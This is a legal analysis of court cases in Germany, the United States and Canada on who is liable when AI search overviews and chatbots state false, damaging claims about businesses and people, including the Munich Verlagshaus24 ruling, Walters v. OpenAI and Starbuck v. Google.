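A Munich publishing house with 12 imprints sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Two searches for this combination in January 2026 produced overviews that began with "Yes" and said that the publisher had a reputation for dubious practices, or that there were signs of them. The overviews connected it with firms that trick people into paid subscriptions. One claimed that the publisher billed customers for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place.

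Both overviews cited as their first source a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning did not mention the publisher, but the court concluded that the claim about telephone calls had evidently come from it. So the software had taken the law firm's accusation against another business and applied it to the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. At some point the overview changed, and the new version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

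On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that Google was a direct interferer, meaning it had committed the violation itself. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, identifies three grounds for this in the judgment.

The court based its decision partly on the language of the overviews. They answered the question in new wording, whereas an ordinary results page shows links and short extracts. They also sorted the material under headings that none of the linked pages used, such as typical features of the scam, and ended with advice on what to do. The court held Google responsible for the output because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

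The judges gave most weight to the fact that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. There was nothing in the pages connecting the publisher with the subscription firms or accusing it of often changing its name. A judge can check this by reading the pages, as with the 40 reviews and the fraud badge.

The remaining ground was that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue. It could not demand that the linked websites withdraw the accusations, because they had not made them. If Google only had to act when a violation was obvious, the publisher could have done nothing about a false claim that took some effort to disprove. This argument is persuasive for claims with no source, but it has no force when a linked page contains the accusation, since the injured company can then pursue the page's author.

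### Why the earlier Google rulings did not help

Google relied on the Federal Court of Justice's lenient rulings on search results and autocomplete. The Munich court accepted those rulings but found that their reasons did not apply to AI overviews. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice had spared search engines from checking pages in advance because nobody could use the internet without search engines, and because search engines have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges replied that the links alone already make the mass of information manageable, so overviews are a convenience. Google also does not need to contact anyone to compare a summary with the pages it came from.

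The reply about comparison is stronger than the one about convenience. Judges are not well placed to decide which features people can do without, and the answer may change as people get used to them. The operator, however, can compare a summary with its sources better than anyone else can, and doing so would have exposed the errors in this case. Such a comparison would not expose a false accusation repeated from a linked page.

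The Munich court distinguished the 2013 autocomplete ruling on the ground that the overview formulated an answer and a suggested search term is not one. The practical result may still be much the same, because the court thought the duty to check an overview might begin only with a complaint, as it does for suggestions. It did not have to decide this, because the publisher had complained twice. But it insisted that, after a complaint, Google could not limit itself to obvious violations.

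The publisher sought an injunction, which German law grants against an interferer without proof of fault. The judgment therefore does not settle whether Google would owe damages for the period before the first complaint.

Google said it would appeal, according to a 12 June Reuters report, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026).

### "Users can check the links"

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly. It also argued that it does not visibly take responsibility for the overview's content, because the links show users that the overview is based on other people's pages.

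The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have found out that it was false. German press law already applies this to newspapers. A headline that makes sense without the article must also be acceptable without it, because some people read only the front page. The overviews were complete answers, and nothing in them warned of errors, so readers had little reason to look further. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

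Evidence about readers' habits supports the court. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5 percent when an overview appeared. Some people who did not click had no doubt found a correct answer in the overview, but people who do not open the pages cannot notice that one of them is about another company.

A general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not change the result in Germany, despite the remark that the overviews contained no warning. Such a notice applies equally to every sentence, so it does not help the reader find the false one. It also does not protect the publisher, who needs protection more than the reader does because the publisher suffers when a customer believes the overview, whether or not the customer ignored a warning.

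### What the publisher lost, and what it won too easily

The court rejected two of the publisher's claims. The first concerned an overview's statement that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. Many respectable firms do, so the statement was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publisher had not shown it to be untrue. The second concerned a statement that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview said this. Readers might at most infer it, and the court would not prohibit text for what readers might infer unless it forced a false factual conclusion on them.

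The ruling goes furthest on customer reviews. Google submitted reviews from several websites in which customers complained about poor service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. It argued that parts of the overview only reported these complaints. The judges held that Google had adopted the complaints by putting them into its own words. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to prove they were true, and the judges did not accept comments by unknown users as proof.

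Read literally, this makes almost any paraphrase the operator's own assertion. A review site is normally responsible for reviewers' comments only after a complaint, but a search engine that summarizes them would have to prove that they are true. Search engines would then be safest leaving criticism of companies out of summaries, even when it is justified and useful to customers. So broad a rule was unnecessary, because the false connection with the subscription firms already supported the most important parts of the injunction.

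German law protects opinions even if they are harsh or badly argued. The court classed the sentence about the publisher's dubious reputation as an opinion but still prohibited it because it rested on a false factual claim. It also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held it. Google was thus responsible for the statement but could not fully rely on the freedom to express it. This can be fair because responsibility protects the company that the statement harms, while freedom of opinion protects people with a view to express, and there was no such person in this case.

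### Perfume imitations in Berlin

The applicant in Berlin belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group and could enforce several EU trade marks. It objected to what Google displayed when people asked for *Duftzwillinge*, or "fragrance twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate the scent of well-known ones. The AI overview explained the term, named sellers of imitations and linked to their sites. If the user named a particular perfume, it listed imitations of that one. Google's AI Mode, where users question the AI directly and can ask follow-up questions, gave similar answers. For some searches, advertisements for perfumes and their imitations appeared above the text under a separate heading.

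The applicant argued that Google was using its trade marks to advertise perfume. The sellers' own websites compared their products with the brands, and nobody claimed that Google had invented the comparisons.

The court rejected this on 1 June. Under EU law a company uses a trade mark only if it has direct or indirect control over the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. According to LG Berlin II, Google met neither condition and merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. An ordinarily attentive user understands that the software condenses search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. Such a user also would not think that Google had any business connection with the perfumes, whereas a shopper might take Amazon for the seller of red-soled shoes.

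On control, the judges found that the overview's content depended only on which published information matched the query according to the model's patterns. They saw no sign that Google favoured its advertising customers. This distinguished the case from Amazon's product search, where Amazon arranged the results to promote its own marketplace. The advertisements above the overview did not help the applicant either, because a search engine does not use a trade mark merely by taking money from advertisers who do.

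A separate claim under unfair competition law failed because Google and the perfume company do not compete. The imitators may have gained customers from the overviews, but Google was not involved in their sales and received nothing for the links in the text.

### Two questions and one disagreement

The outcomes are compatible because one court asked whether a false accusation violated a company's right to its reputation, while the other asked whether a list of real products counted as advertising. An article about perfume imitations is a magazine's own text, but publishing it does not make the magazine a perfume seller. The Berlin court could therefore have accepted that the overviews were Google's own words and still refused the injunction.

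The Berlin court said more than that, however, and its description of the product contradicts the Munich court's on two points. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on the content. Both statements are true, but of different things, since Google controls how the system selects and condenses pages but does not decide what any particular answer will contain. The European test of an active role also leaves open which kind of control matters.

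The other disagreement is about readers. The Munich judges imagined someone who takes the overview as a finished answer, and the Berlin judges someone who recognizes it as a digest of other people's pages. Real readers probably do both, believing the overview because they assume it reports what some website has said. The Berlin description is therefore a poor defence for an accusation without a source, because readers find an accusation more credible when they think someone else has reported it.

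The Berlin finding that a summary's text depends only on published information also does not hold on the Munich facts, because the law firm had published a warning, but nobody had published one about the publisher. To reconcile the two approaches, courts should apply the Berlin reasoning only to summaries that reproduce their sources correctly. The Munich reasoning is strongest for summaries that do not. The treatment of the customer reviews falls in between, and there the courts do conflict, because the Munich court treated a paraphrase as adoption and the Berlin court did not.

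The Berlin applicant had also stressed that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint about somebody else's infringement, a claim that a trade mark owner could still bring. Neither regional court's decision binds the other court.

An earlier judgment from Frankfurt avoided the dispute over authorship by using competition law. On 10 September 2025 the regional court dismissed a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview because it found that the overview was not false, but it accepted in principle that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, PPC Land reports. Such a claim concerns what Google does to a business that depends on its search engine, so the judge may not need to decide whose words the overview contains.

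In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno groups the Munich and Frankfurt judgments with rulings from Hamburg and Hamm and sees them as converging on holding the operator responsible. He does not discuss the Berlin judgment, the obvious counterexample. The Federal Court of Justice may address the wider question in an appeal from Hamm about a chatbot.

### Wolf River and Keene

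American courts have similar cases before them but have decided less. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling their contracts. Former customers said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. The company filed a defamation suit in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Four of its officers, whom some AI overviews had named, joined the case. In their complaint, they say that none of the sites Google linked to had reported such a lawsuit, according to *Large Libel Models*, Libertarian Guide's repost of an article by the law professor Eugene Volokh.

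Google moved the case to federal court but missed the deadline for doing so. Wolf River had already sent Google a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, which showed that the case was large enough for federal court, according to Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota courts on 9 January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. The judge ruled only on the deadline, not on whether Google was the speaker.

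If the complaint is right about the linked pages, Google will have difficulty using Section 230 to defend the overview, because nobody else provided the information that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit. Google might cite *O'Kroley*, in which the court protected it despite a misleading snippet, but in that case Google had only shortened a page from a law digest, and every word came from the digest.

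A case in Illinois has gone further. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison became the television series *Black Bird*. In May 2025 Google's AI generated answers stating that Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One answer cited Wikipedia, which according to Keene contains no such claim. The system may have confused Keene with the suspect, and a single article about both men would be enough to cause that error.

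Google argued that overviews are starting points for research rather than statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue because the parties disagreed about whether the disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the new complaint accuses Google of publishing further false statements as late as 28 September, including that Keene was a drug "kingpin" and had a weapons conviction.

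Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove that Google knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. He relies on his complaints to Google from May 2025 onwards and on an apology that he says Google sent him privately. *Zeran* made such complaints irrelevant to a host's liability for defamation, but they matter as evidence of fault when the statement is the company's own. Google may reply that it knew the old answer was wrong but could not know what the system would write the following year. The hardest issue in the case is probably whether continuing to run the system after several complaints amounts to recklessness about its next answer.

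### One sentence about a ferry

The cases mix accurate and inaccurate material in different ways, so it helps to follow a single source. Suppose a local newspaper prints this sentence: "Inspectors kept the Alma in port for two days in May because six life jackets were torn." The *Alma* is a ferry owned by a company called Brandt. A blog reports that a passenger drowned in May after falling from the *Alma II*, a boat that another company runs on a different lake. Someone asks a search engine whether the *Alma* is safe, and its AI could answer in any of the ways below. In the first two rows, suppose the newspaper was wrong and a storm had kept the ferry in port.

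| Version | Text of the summary | Source of the falsehood | Whose statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The local paper reported: "Inspectors kept the Alma in port for two days in May because six life jackets were torn." | The newspaper | The newspaper's |
| Paraphrase | In May, inspectors held the Alma in port for two days over six torn life jackets. | The newspaper | The newspaper's under the American test; the operator's if a court follows the Munich view of reviews |
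| Merger | Inspectors held the Alma in port in May after a passenger drowned and they found torn life jackets. | The combination of two accurate pages | The operator's |
| Invention | Brandt is on trial for manslaughter over the Alma. | The AI system | The operator's |

The quotation is close to an ordinary search result. Section 230 protects the operator because the newspaper supplied both the words and the error. A German court would probably require the operator to act only after a complaint, since a sentence in quotation marks with a named source does not look like the operator's own. The operator can still mislead readers by choosing that sentence over, say, a later report that Brandt had replaced the life jackets, but it is only choosing whose words to show.

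In the paraphrase, the operator has written every word but added nothing false. An American judge who follows *Henderson* would ask whether the change affected only the form. In Germany, the answer depends on which of the two judgments the court finds more convincing. The better solution is to treat an accurate paraphrase like the quotation until somebody complains, because the operator could not have found the error by comparing the sentence with its source, and Brandt can demand a correction from the newspaper. This argument is weaker if the summary leaves out its source, because a flat "No, the Alma is unsafe" looks like the operator's own judgment.

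Paraphrases can also be inaccurate by degrees. "Inspectors took the Alma out of service over unsafe life jackets" leaves out the two days and the number six, so a reader may imagine a much more serious problem. Chief Judge Kozinski's example of the missing "not" helps here, since the question is whether the change makes the sentence damaging in a way that the original was not, but two judges could easily disagree about the answer.

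The merger resembles the Munich case. Each page is accurate, and an operator could point to one source for the drowning and another for the life jackets. But neither page connects the drowning with Brandt's ferry, and that connection ruins Brandt's summer. If the software links the sentence to the newspaper's article, the newspaper also has a grievance, because readers will think it made the accusation.

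An invented claim is the easiest version to attribute to the operator, but it may be the hardest to prove was invented, because the operator might say that some page in the model's training data had mentioned a trial. Since the operator offered certain pages as the basis of its answer, a court can fairly judge the answer against those pages, as the Munich judges did, and leave it to the operator to produce another. If the operator finds one, the sentence is a paraphrase with a misleading link.

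### When the host also writes the verdict

A search engine summarizes pages that other companies host, but on the social network X, one company can both host a post and provide the AI answer about it. Users who see a suspicious video can reply "@Grok is this true?", and Grok, the company's AI system, answers. Villanueva points out that the company runs the network that spreads the video, the model that evaluates it and the page that displays the video and the answer.

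Suppose an X user posts an old video of a collapsed bridge and claims it shows yesterday's earthquake. Villanueva thinks X can still argue that Grok is a neutral tool if Grok merely lists news reports about the earthquake. That argument is much weaker if Grok answers that the video is genuine, because nobody else has supplied that verdict. So X, which hosts the video, can also be the speaker of Grok's answer.

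Grok's verdict can do harm whether it rejects a post or confirms it. When Grok wrongly calls a photographer's genuine picture a fake, Grok has made the only defamatory statement. When a user accuses a baker of poisoning dogs and Grok confirms it, the confirmation gives readers a reason to believe what they might have dismissed as gossip, so X could not convincingly argue that Grok added nothing to what made the post unlawful. Anyone who repeats a libel as true makes a new statement, and the Munich overviews did much the same when they answered a search for a scam with "Yes".

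Owning both parts of the service also matters for the European safe harbour, which depends on what the host knows. If Grok writes that the accusation against the baker is false, X arguably now knows this. X could answer, citing the *YouTube* judgment, that only software had assessed the post and no employee had read the exchange. The baker can remove the doubt by sending X a notice that includes Grok's answer.

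Villanueva proposes that platforms pass widely shared claims about wars and disasters to a human reviewer instead of letting the system answer immediately. This would probably reduce errors, but it would also make the company's responsibility clearer. A verdict that an employee has read and approved is the company's own by any of the tests, and the company could no longer plead that nobody had seen it. A platform that considers only its legal risk therefore has some reason to let the system answer without review, much as services once had reason under *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* not to read what they carried.

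## Chatbot answers: developer, deployer and user

The Munich court could attribute an AI Overview to Google because the judges read the linked pages and found that none contained the accusation. Many chatbot answers have no links. The developer trained the model on a vast amount of other people's text, and the user typed the question that prompted the answer. If a booking site's chatbot falsely accuses an innkeeper of fraud, the developer, the site and the user can each blame one of the others.

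In the United States, the developer might also invoke Section 230 and argue that the accusation came from "another information content provider". Lawyers have disagreed about this argument since ChatGPT appeared.

### The argument for the shield

ChatGPT learned from sentences that its developer, OpenAI, mostly did not write, and it produces nothing until a user types something. On one view, the model therefore only selects and arranges material from other people, much as a feed arranges posts, and Section 230 protects that kind of work. The law professor Jess Miers argued in 2023 that the statute should cover ChatGPT. Some defenders of this view point out that models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, according to Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*

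Henderson and his co-authors, who have no connection to the *Henderson* case about public records, accept part of the argument. They place models on a spectrum between a search engine, which retrieves text, and a "creative engine", which composes it. A model that recites a newspaper article or reuses facts the user has just pasted in is close to a search engine. But they think most output is nearer the creative end, where any copied snippets are short.

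Defenders can also cite *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a federal trial judge in California held in December 2024 that a website keeps its legal immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate content. The law firm Crowell & Moring discusses the ruling in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The ruling helps a chatbot's developer only a little, because a chatbot writes its answers instead of moderating posts that users wrote.

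A more practical argument is that excluding generative AI from Section 230 would harm useful services. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* warns that some companies, especially small ones, would find the legal risk too great and give up. Henderson and colleagues share some of this worry, since no technique eliminates false output and very broad liability might make it impossible to offer models at all. This is a good reason for Congress to write a new rule, but it doesn't show that Section 230 already covers generative AI. The argument may still influence judges. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible, partly because some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral".

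### The argument against it

Opponents point to the definition of an information content provider, which covers anyone responsible for content "in whole or in part", so OpenAI's share need not be the largest. OpenAI chooses the training text, pays people to write and rate sample answers, and sets the instructions the model follows. Christopher Cox, the statute's co-author, said in 2023 that Section 230 "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, as Reason recounts. A legislator's opinion 27 years after the law passed doesn't bind a court, but Justice Gorsuch made a similar remark at the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or digesting what others have written.

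Miers has since changed her mind about whether the statute covers chatbots. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' own editorial framing, and that developers are therefore at least partial creators of the output and not covered by the statute. She would like a new immunity designed for generative AI.

*Large Libel Models?*, by Eugene Volokh, answers the point about training text by observing that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and that nobody excuses their libels for that reason. Baughman (2026) repeats the argument in *Defamation by chatbot*. She is not neutral, since she represents the plaintiff in *Starbuck v. Google*, but the argument is sound. Section 230 protects information from somebody else, and words on their own are not information. A model may have learned the name of a radio host from one page and the word "embezzled" from another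 without anyone having written that the host embezzled money. Similarly, the kidnapper in the Fourth Circuit's example cuts letters out of a magazine to make a message that the magazine never printed.

The chatbot itself does not fit the definition of a provider, which covers a "person or entity". Volokh also objects that if the chatbot were the other provider, anyone it defamed would have nobody to sue.

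The argument against the shield is weaker when somebody had already written the falsehood. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported a fraud conviction, and a chatbot trained on the article repeats it accurately. The information then came from the newspaper, even if the wording is new and the answer names no source. Baughman claims success only where the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That would be a heavy burden, which an innkeeper mentioned three times on the internet might meet but a politician could not. Since only the developer can search its training data, a fairer rule would require the developer to produce the earlier source if it wants the shield.

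American trial courts have ruled against the Section 230 shield in some related cases. In March 2026, a federal judge in California rejected Meta's defence in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same month, the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had concentrated on how Facebook's algorithms spread the material. Goldman describes both cases in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), and adds that the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway because the judge found that federal securities law displaced their claims. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel see such rulings more as a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims than as a retreat from Section 230. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts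 have become more reluctant to apply the shield to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for early dismissal. A chatbot's answer should be an easier case for the plaintiff than *Bouck*, because in *Bouck* an advertiser had at least started the advertisement.

Congress has not settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 to deny it that protection, and Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Henderson and colleagues note that the bill suggests AI might otherwise be protected. This inference is weak because the sponsors presented the bill as a clarification.

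Henderson and colleagues raise a more awkward problem about incentives. A developer that pays contractors to write careful model answers makes its chatbot safer, but also makes the output look more like the company's own speech. A developer that relies on user ratings instead has a better claim to Section 230 protection, but its users can corrupt the model. Prodigy faced much the same choice in 1995, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove it. Henderson and colleagues suggest using subsection (c)(2), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material even if nobody else created it. Baughman answers that this subsection assumes a platform is moderating other people's content. Even on the broader reading, it would only stop a plaintiff from using the developer's safety work against it, and would not protect the developer from liability for a false answer that its filters missed.

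### When the user asks for something false

Henderson and colleagues use four prompts about a man called Brian Lee to examine the user's part in the answer. In each hypothetical case, the model falsely replies that Lee committed a robbery.

1. an open question about who Lee is;
2. a question about which crimes he has committed;
3. a request for facts to back up the claim that he carried out a robbery on a particular night in March 2023;
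4. a request for a story in which somebody of that name is a robber.

They think the AI's reply to the open question is a false statement of fact, and that its reply to the question about Lee's crimes probably is too. The story is fiction, and the user knows it. If the user then posts it as news, he has defamed Lee and the developer should not be liable. They consider the request for factual support ambiguous because the user may want a story or may believe the accusation.

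Neither of the general positions on Section 230 fits all four prompts. The open question contained no accusation, so defenders of the shield cannot attribute the accusation to the user just because the user prompted the reply. The request for support is harder to classify because the user named the crime and the date, but the model might add two witnesses and a police report. The developer would then be the source of the evidence for the user's accusation. Invented evidence can make people believe a rumour, so the developer would have trouble denying responsibility for it under the American test of material contribution.

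The argument against Section 230 protection is weaker when the accusation comes entirely from the user. Suppose the user types "Lee robbed the chemist's on Friday, I seen him" and asks for a polite letter to the landlord. The model corrects the grammar and adds a greeting. Chief Judge Kozinski allowed an editor to correct spelling without losing protection, and the model has done the same kind of editing. Section 230 should therefore protect the developer, even though almost all the words in the letter are new. A rule that generative AI is never protected, as the Hawley bill proposed, would give the wrong result here.

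Some users deliberately get around a chatbot's safeguards. Miers finds it hard to justify holding a company liable in such cases if it took reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues think a court might treat the user as the real cause of the harm, especially if the user wrote the model an elaborate script, though a plaintiff could still argue that the developer should have taken better precautions. Goldman has suggested that the law may end up treating the model and its user as some sort of co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

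The user's request often decides a defamation claim before the question of Section 230 arises. A statement must reach a third party, so Lee has no claim if he is the only person who asked. A user who set out to extract a falsehood is also unlikely to believe it. *Walters v. OpenAI* was somewhat similar, though the user there had only wanted a summary.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters presents two American radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the group's board and had been Walters's friend for more than a decade, asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint.

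OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in sections of the document and received an accurate summary. He then opened a new session and pasted only a link. The version he was using had no internet access, and it first replied that it could not read documents online. After more requests, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of defrauding it and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit. Riehl had the real complaint and a press release about it. He established within about an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, and he never published it.

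Walters sued in Georgia. OpenAI argued at first that ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason let the case continue in a one-page order, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports. OpenAI's argument deserved to fail, because a system can write a false accusation even when it leaves a person to decide what to do next.

In May 2025 Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the judge gave three reasons, each enough on its own to defeat Walters's claim.

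The judge found that the summary had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction. A line under the text box warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the lawsuit was filed after the model was trained. The judge added that Riehl had not believed the summary.

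The ruling on meaning depends heavily on who was reading. An employer who looked up Walters on ChatGPT before hiring him, without the complaint at hand, would have had fewer reasons to doubt the answer. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if general disclaimers were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be over. Henderson and colleagues doubt that disclaimers are enough. Lawyers have filed invented cases in court despite the warnings, and OpenAI itself advertised "Instant Answers" in an app store. As models improve, a warning that users have seen many times will also do less to help them spot the rare wrong answer.

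The judge also found no fault. As a public figure, Walters had to show that OpenAI knew the summary was false or was reckless about it, and he had no evidence of either. She held that he would also have lost under the easier standard of negligence. Walters argued that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. Walters could have shown negligence with evidence that OpenAI left out precautions a reasonable company takes, but he offered none and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts industry-leading. Goldman notes that when care is measured by industry practice, the largest company more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

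Finally, Walters had no damages. He admitted in his deposition that the incident had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

OpenAI did not list Section 230 among the authorities in its brief. Its lawyers wrote that the outcome would have been the same for a newspaper, a book or a blog, all of which can be speakers. OpenAI therefore won on grounds that would also have protected a human author, and the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's words came from someone else. Goldman thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak.

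Liability may next fall on those who republish chatbot answers. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a newspaper that republished such an answer would be more exposed to liability than the developer. OpenAI's terms tell users to check what they receive. That warning supports the developer's defence, and it is also evidence of carelessness against a journalist who ignores it.

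### Starbuck v. Google

Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, had evidence that Walters lacked, because he had complained to Google for almost two years. In December 2023 he discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, naming Google's chief executive, and a Google employee began to correspond with him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

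He sued in Delaware that October over 22 statements that Google's AI had produced after those letters. They included claims that he had taken part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg, as well as mentions of a fictitious former wife. According to Starbuck, the system had also invented its sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

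On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Her opinion, Adams (2026), does not mention Section 230. Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice, the kind of fault that a public figure must prove. For the purposes of the motion, it accepted that an AI output "can be defamatory", so the judge took no position on that either. Google may still raise Section 230 later. It would have to name someone else as the provider of statements that apparently nobody had made before, which could explain why it did not start with that defence.

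Google cited *Walters* to argue that no reasonable reader would have believed the output. Adams answered that under Delaware law it does not matter whether the recipient actually believed a statement. She added that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides exchanged evidence, which showed what warnings Riehl had seen, while in Delaware nobody had yet established which disclaimers appeared to which users. She left the effect of the disclaimers to be decided later.

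On publication, the judge accepted several allegations that may not hold up later in the case. One was that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that the plaintiff wanted the court to distrust everything the system wrote about him except this. Google's argument is technically stronger, because a chatbot's account of its own history is as likely to be invented as its other statements. But a Delaware judge must at this stage accept an allegation that is merely possible, and she thought it possible that the system kept track of its users. She likewise accepted an alleged admission that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people such as Starbuck.

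The letters to the legal department are stronger evidence. Starbuck must eventually show that the particular people at Google who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and it isn't obvious who they are, since no employee publishes any given answer. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to its engineers. Judge Adams declined to rule out that the legal department includes people responsible for policing the output, and remarked that managing such a system is surely a team effort. She also did not know whether the letters quoted any of the 22 statements. If they did, Google will have to explain why it left a known falsehood uncorrected. If they described only earlier statements, Google can argue that it did not know what the system would write next. The same difficulty arises in Keene's case.

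### A public answer from Grok

Riehl read ChatGPT's summary privately, whereas Grok's answers to users on X appear under Grok's name where others can read them. In one such answer, Grok stated that taxpayers' money financed Campact, a German campaigning organization that relies on donations. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued an interim order forbidding xAI, Grok's developer, to spread the claim. The court treated xAI as having adopted the claim by publishing it through Grok's account.

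The order is preliminary, so it carries less weight than a full judgment. The court fairly easily applied a rule about human posts to a machine-written one, since an account holder is normally responsible for what is published under the account's name. Campact did not need to prove fault to obtain an injunction, so the arguments about knowledge that are central to *Starbuck* did not affect the result. The user whose question prompted the answer was not the speaker.

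### One company's model under another company's name

OpenAI, Google and xAI each offered their own model, but often a second company stands between the developer and the user. In American law, that company has a better argument for Section 230 immunity than the developer does. Henderson and colleagues give the example of HuggingFace Chat, a service that offers only models built by others. They think it probably has immunity even if the models' creators do not. If the developer is denied immunity because it counts as an information content provider, then the service hosting its model is showing information from another provider, which is what Section 230 protects.

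A hotel-booking site could try the same argument about its chatbot. But the site has given the chatbot its own name, documents and instructions, so it may be responsible "in part" for what the chatbot says. It looks more like a company with a new way of talking to its customers than a service that offers a choice of models. Courts outside the United States have ruled on companies in roughly that position, and a Chinese court has ruled on a developer that dealt with users directly.

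### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The answer indicated that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards, and learned that the airline did not allow this. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the website, which had the correct rule.

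Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part" of the airline's website. Low (2024), in *Re*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, considers this passage one of the two that matter most. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

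Attributing the chatbot's answer to the airline was not enough to make the airline liable. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, Rivers also had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had relied on the information and lost money. He found all of these in the February 2024 decision and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

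The decision became famous partly because Air Canada's argument was so weak. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a message to the same list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on Barry Sookman's blog, treats it as a small step beyond earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. It may not go beyond them at all, because the chatbot was probably much simpler than a modern language model. Moffatt used it in the month when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline never explained how it worked.

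### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

The Hamm appeal court in Germany considered a chatbot that invented its answers. It was on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company in Recklinghausen whose managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot answered questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked it whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. In reply to two more questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments". Those two titles do not exist in Germany, and neither doctor had completed specialist training.

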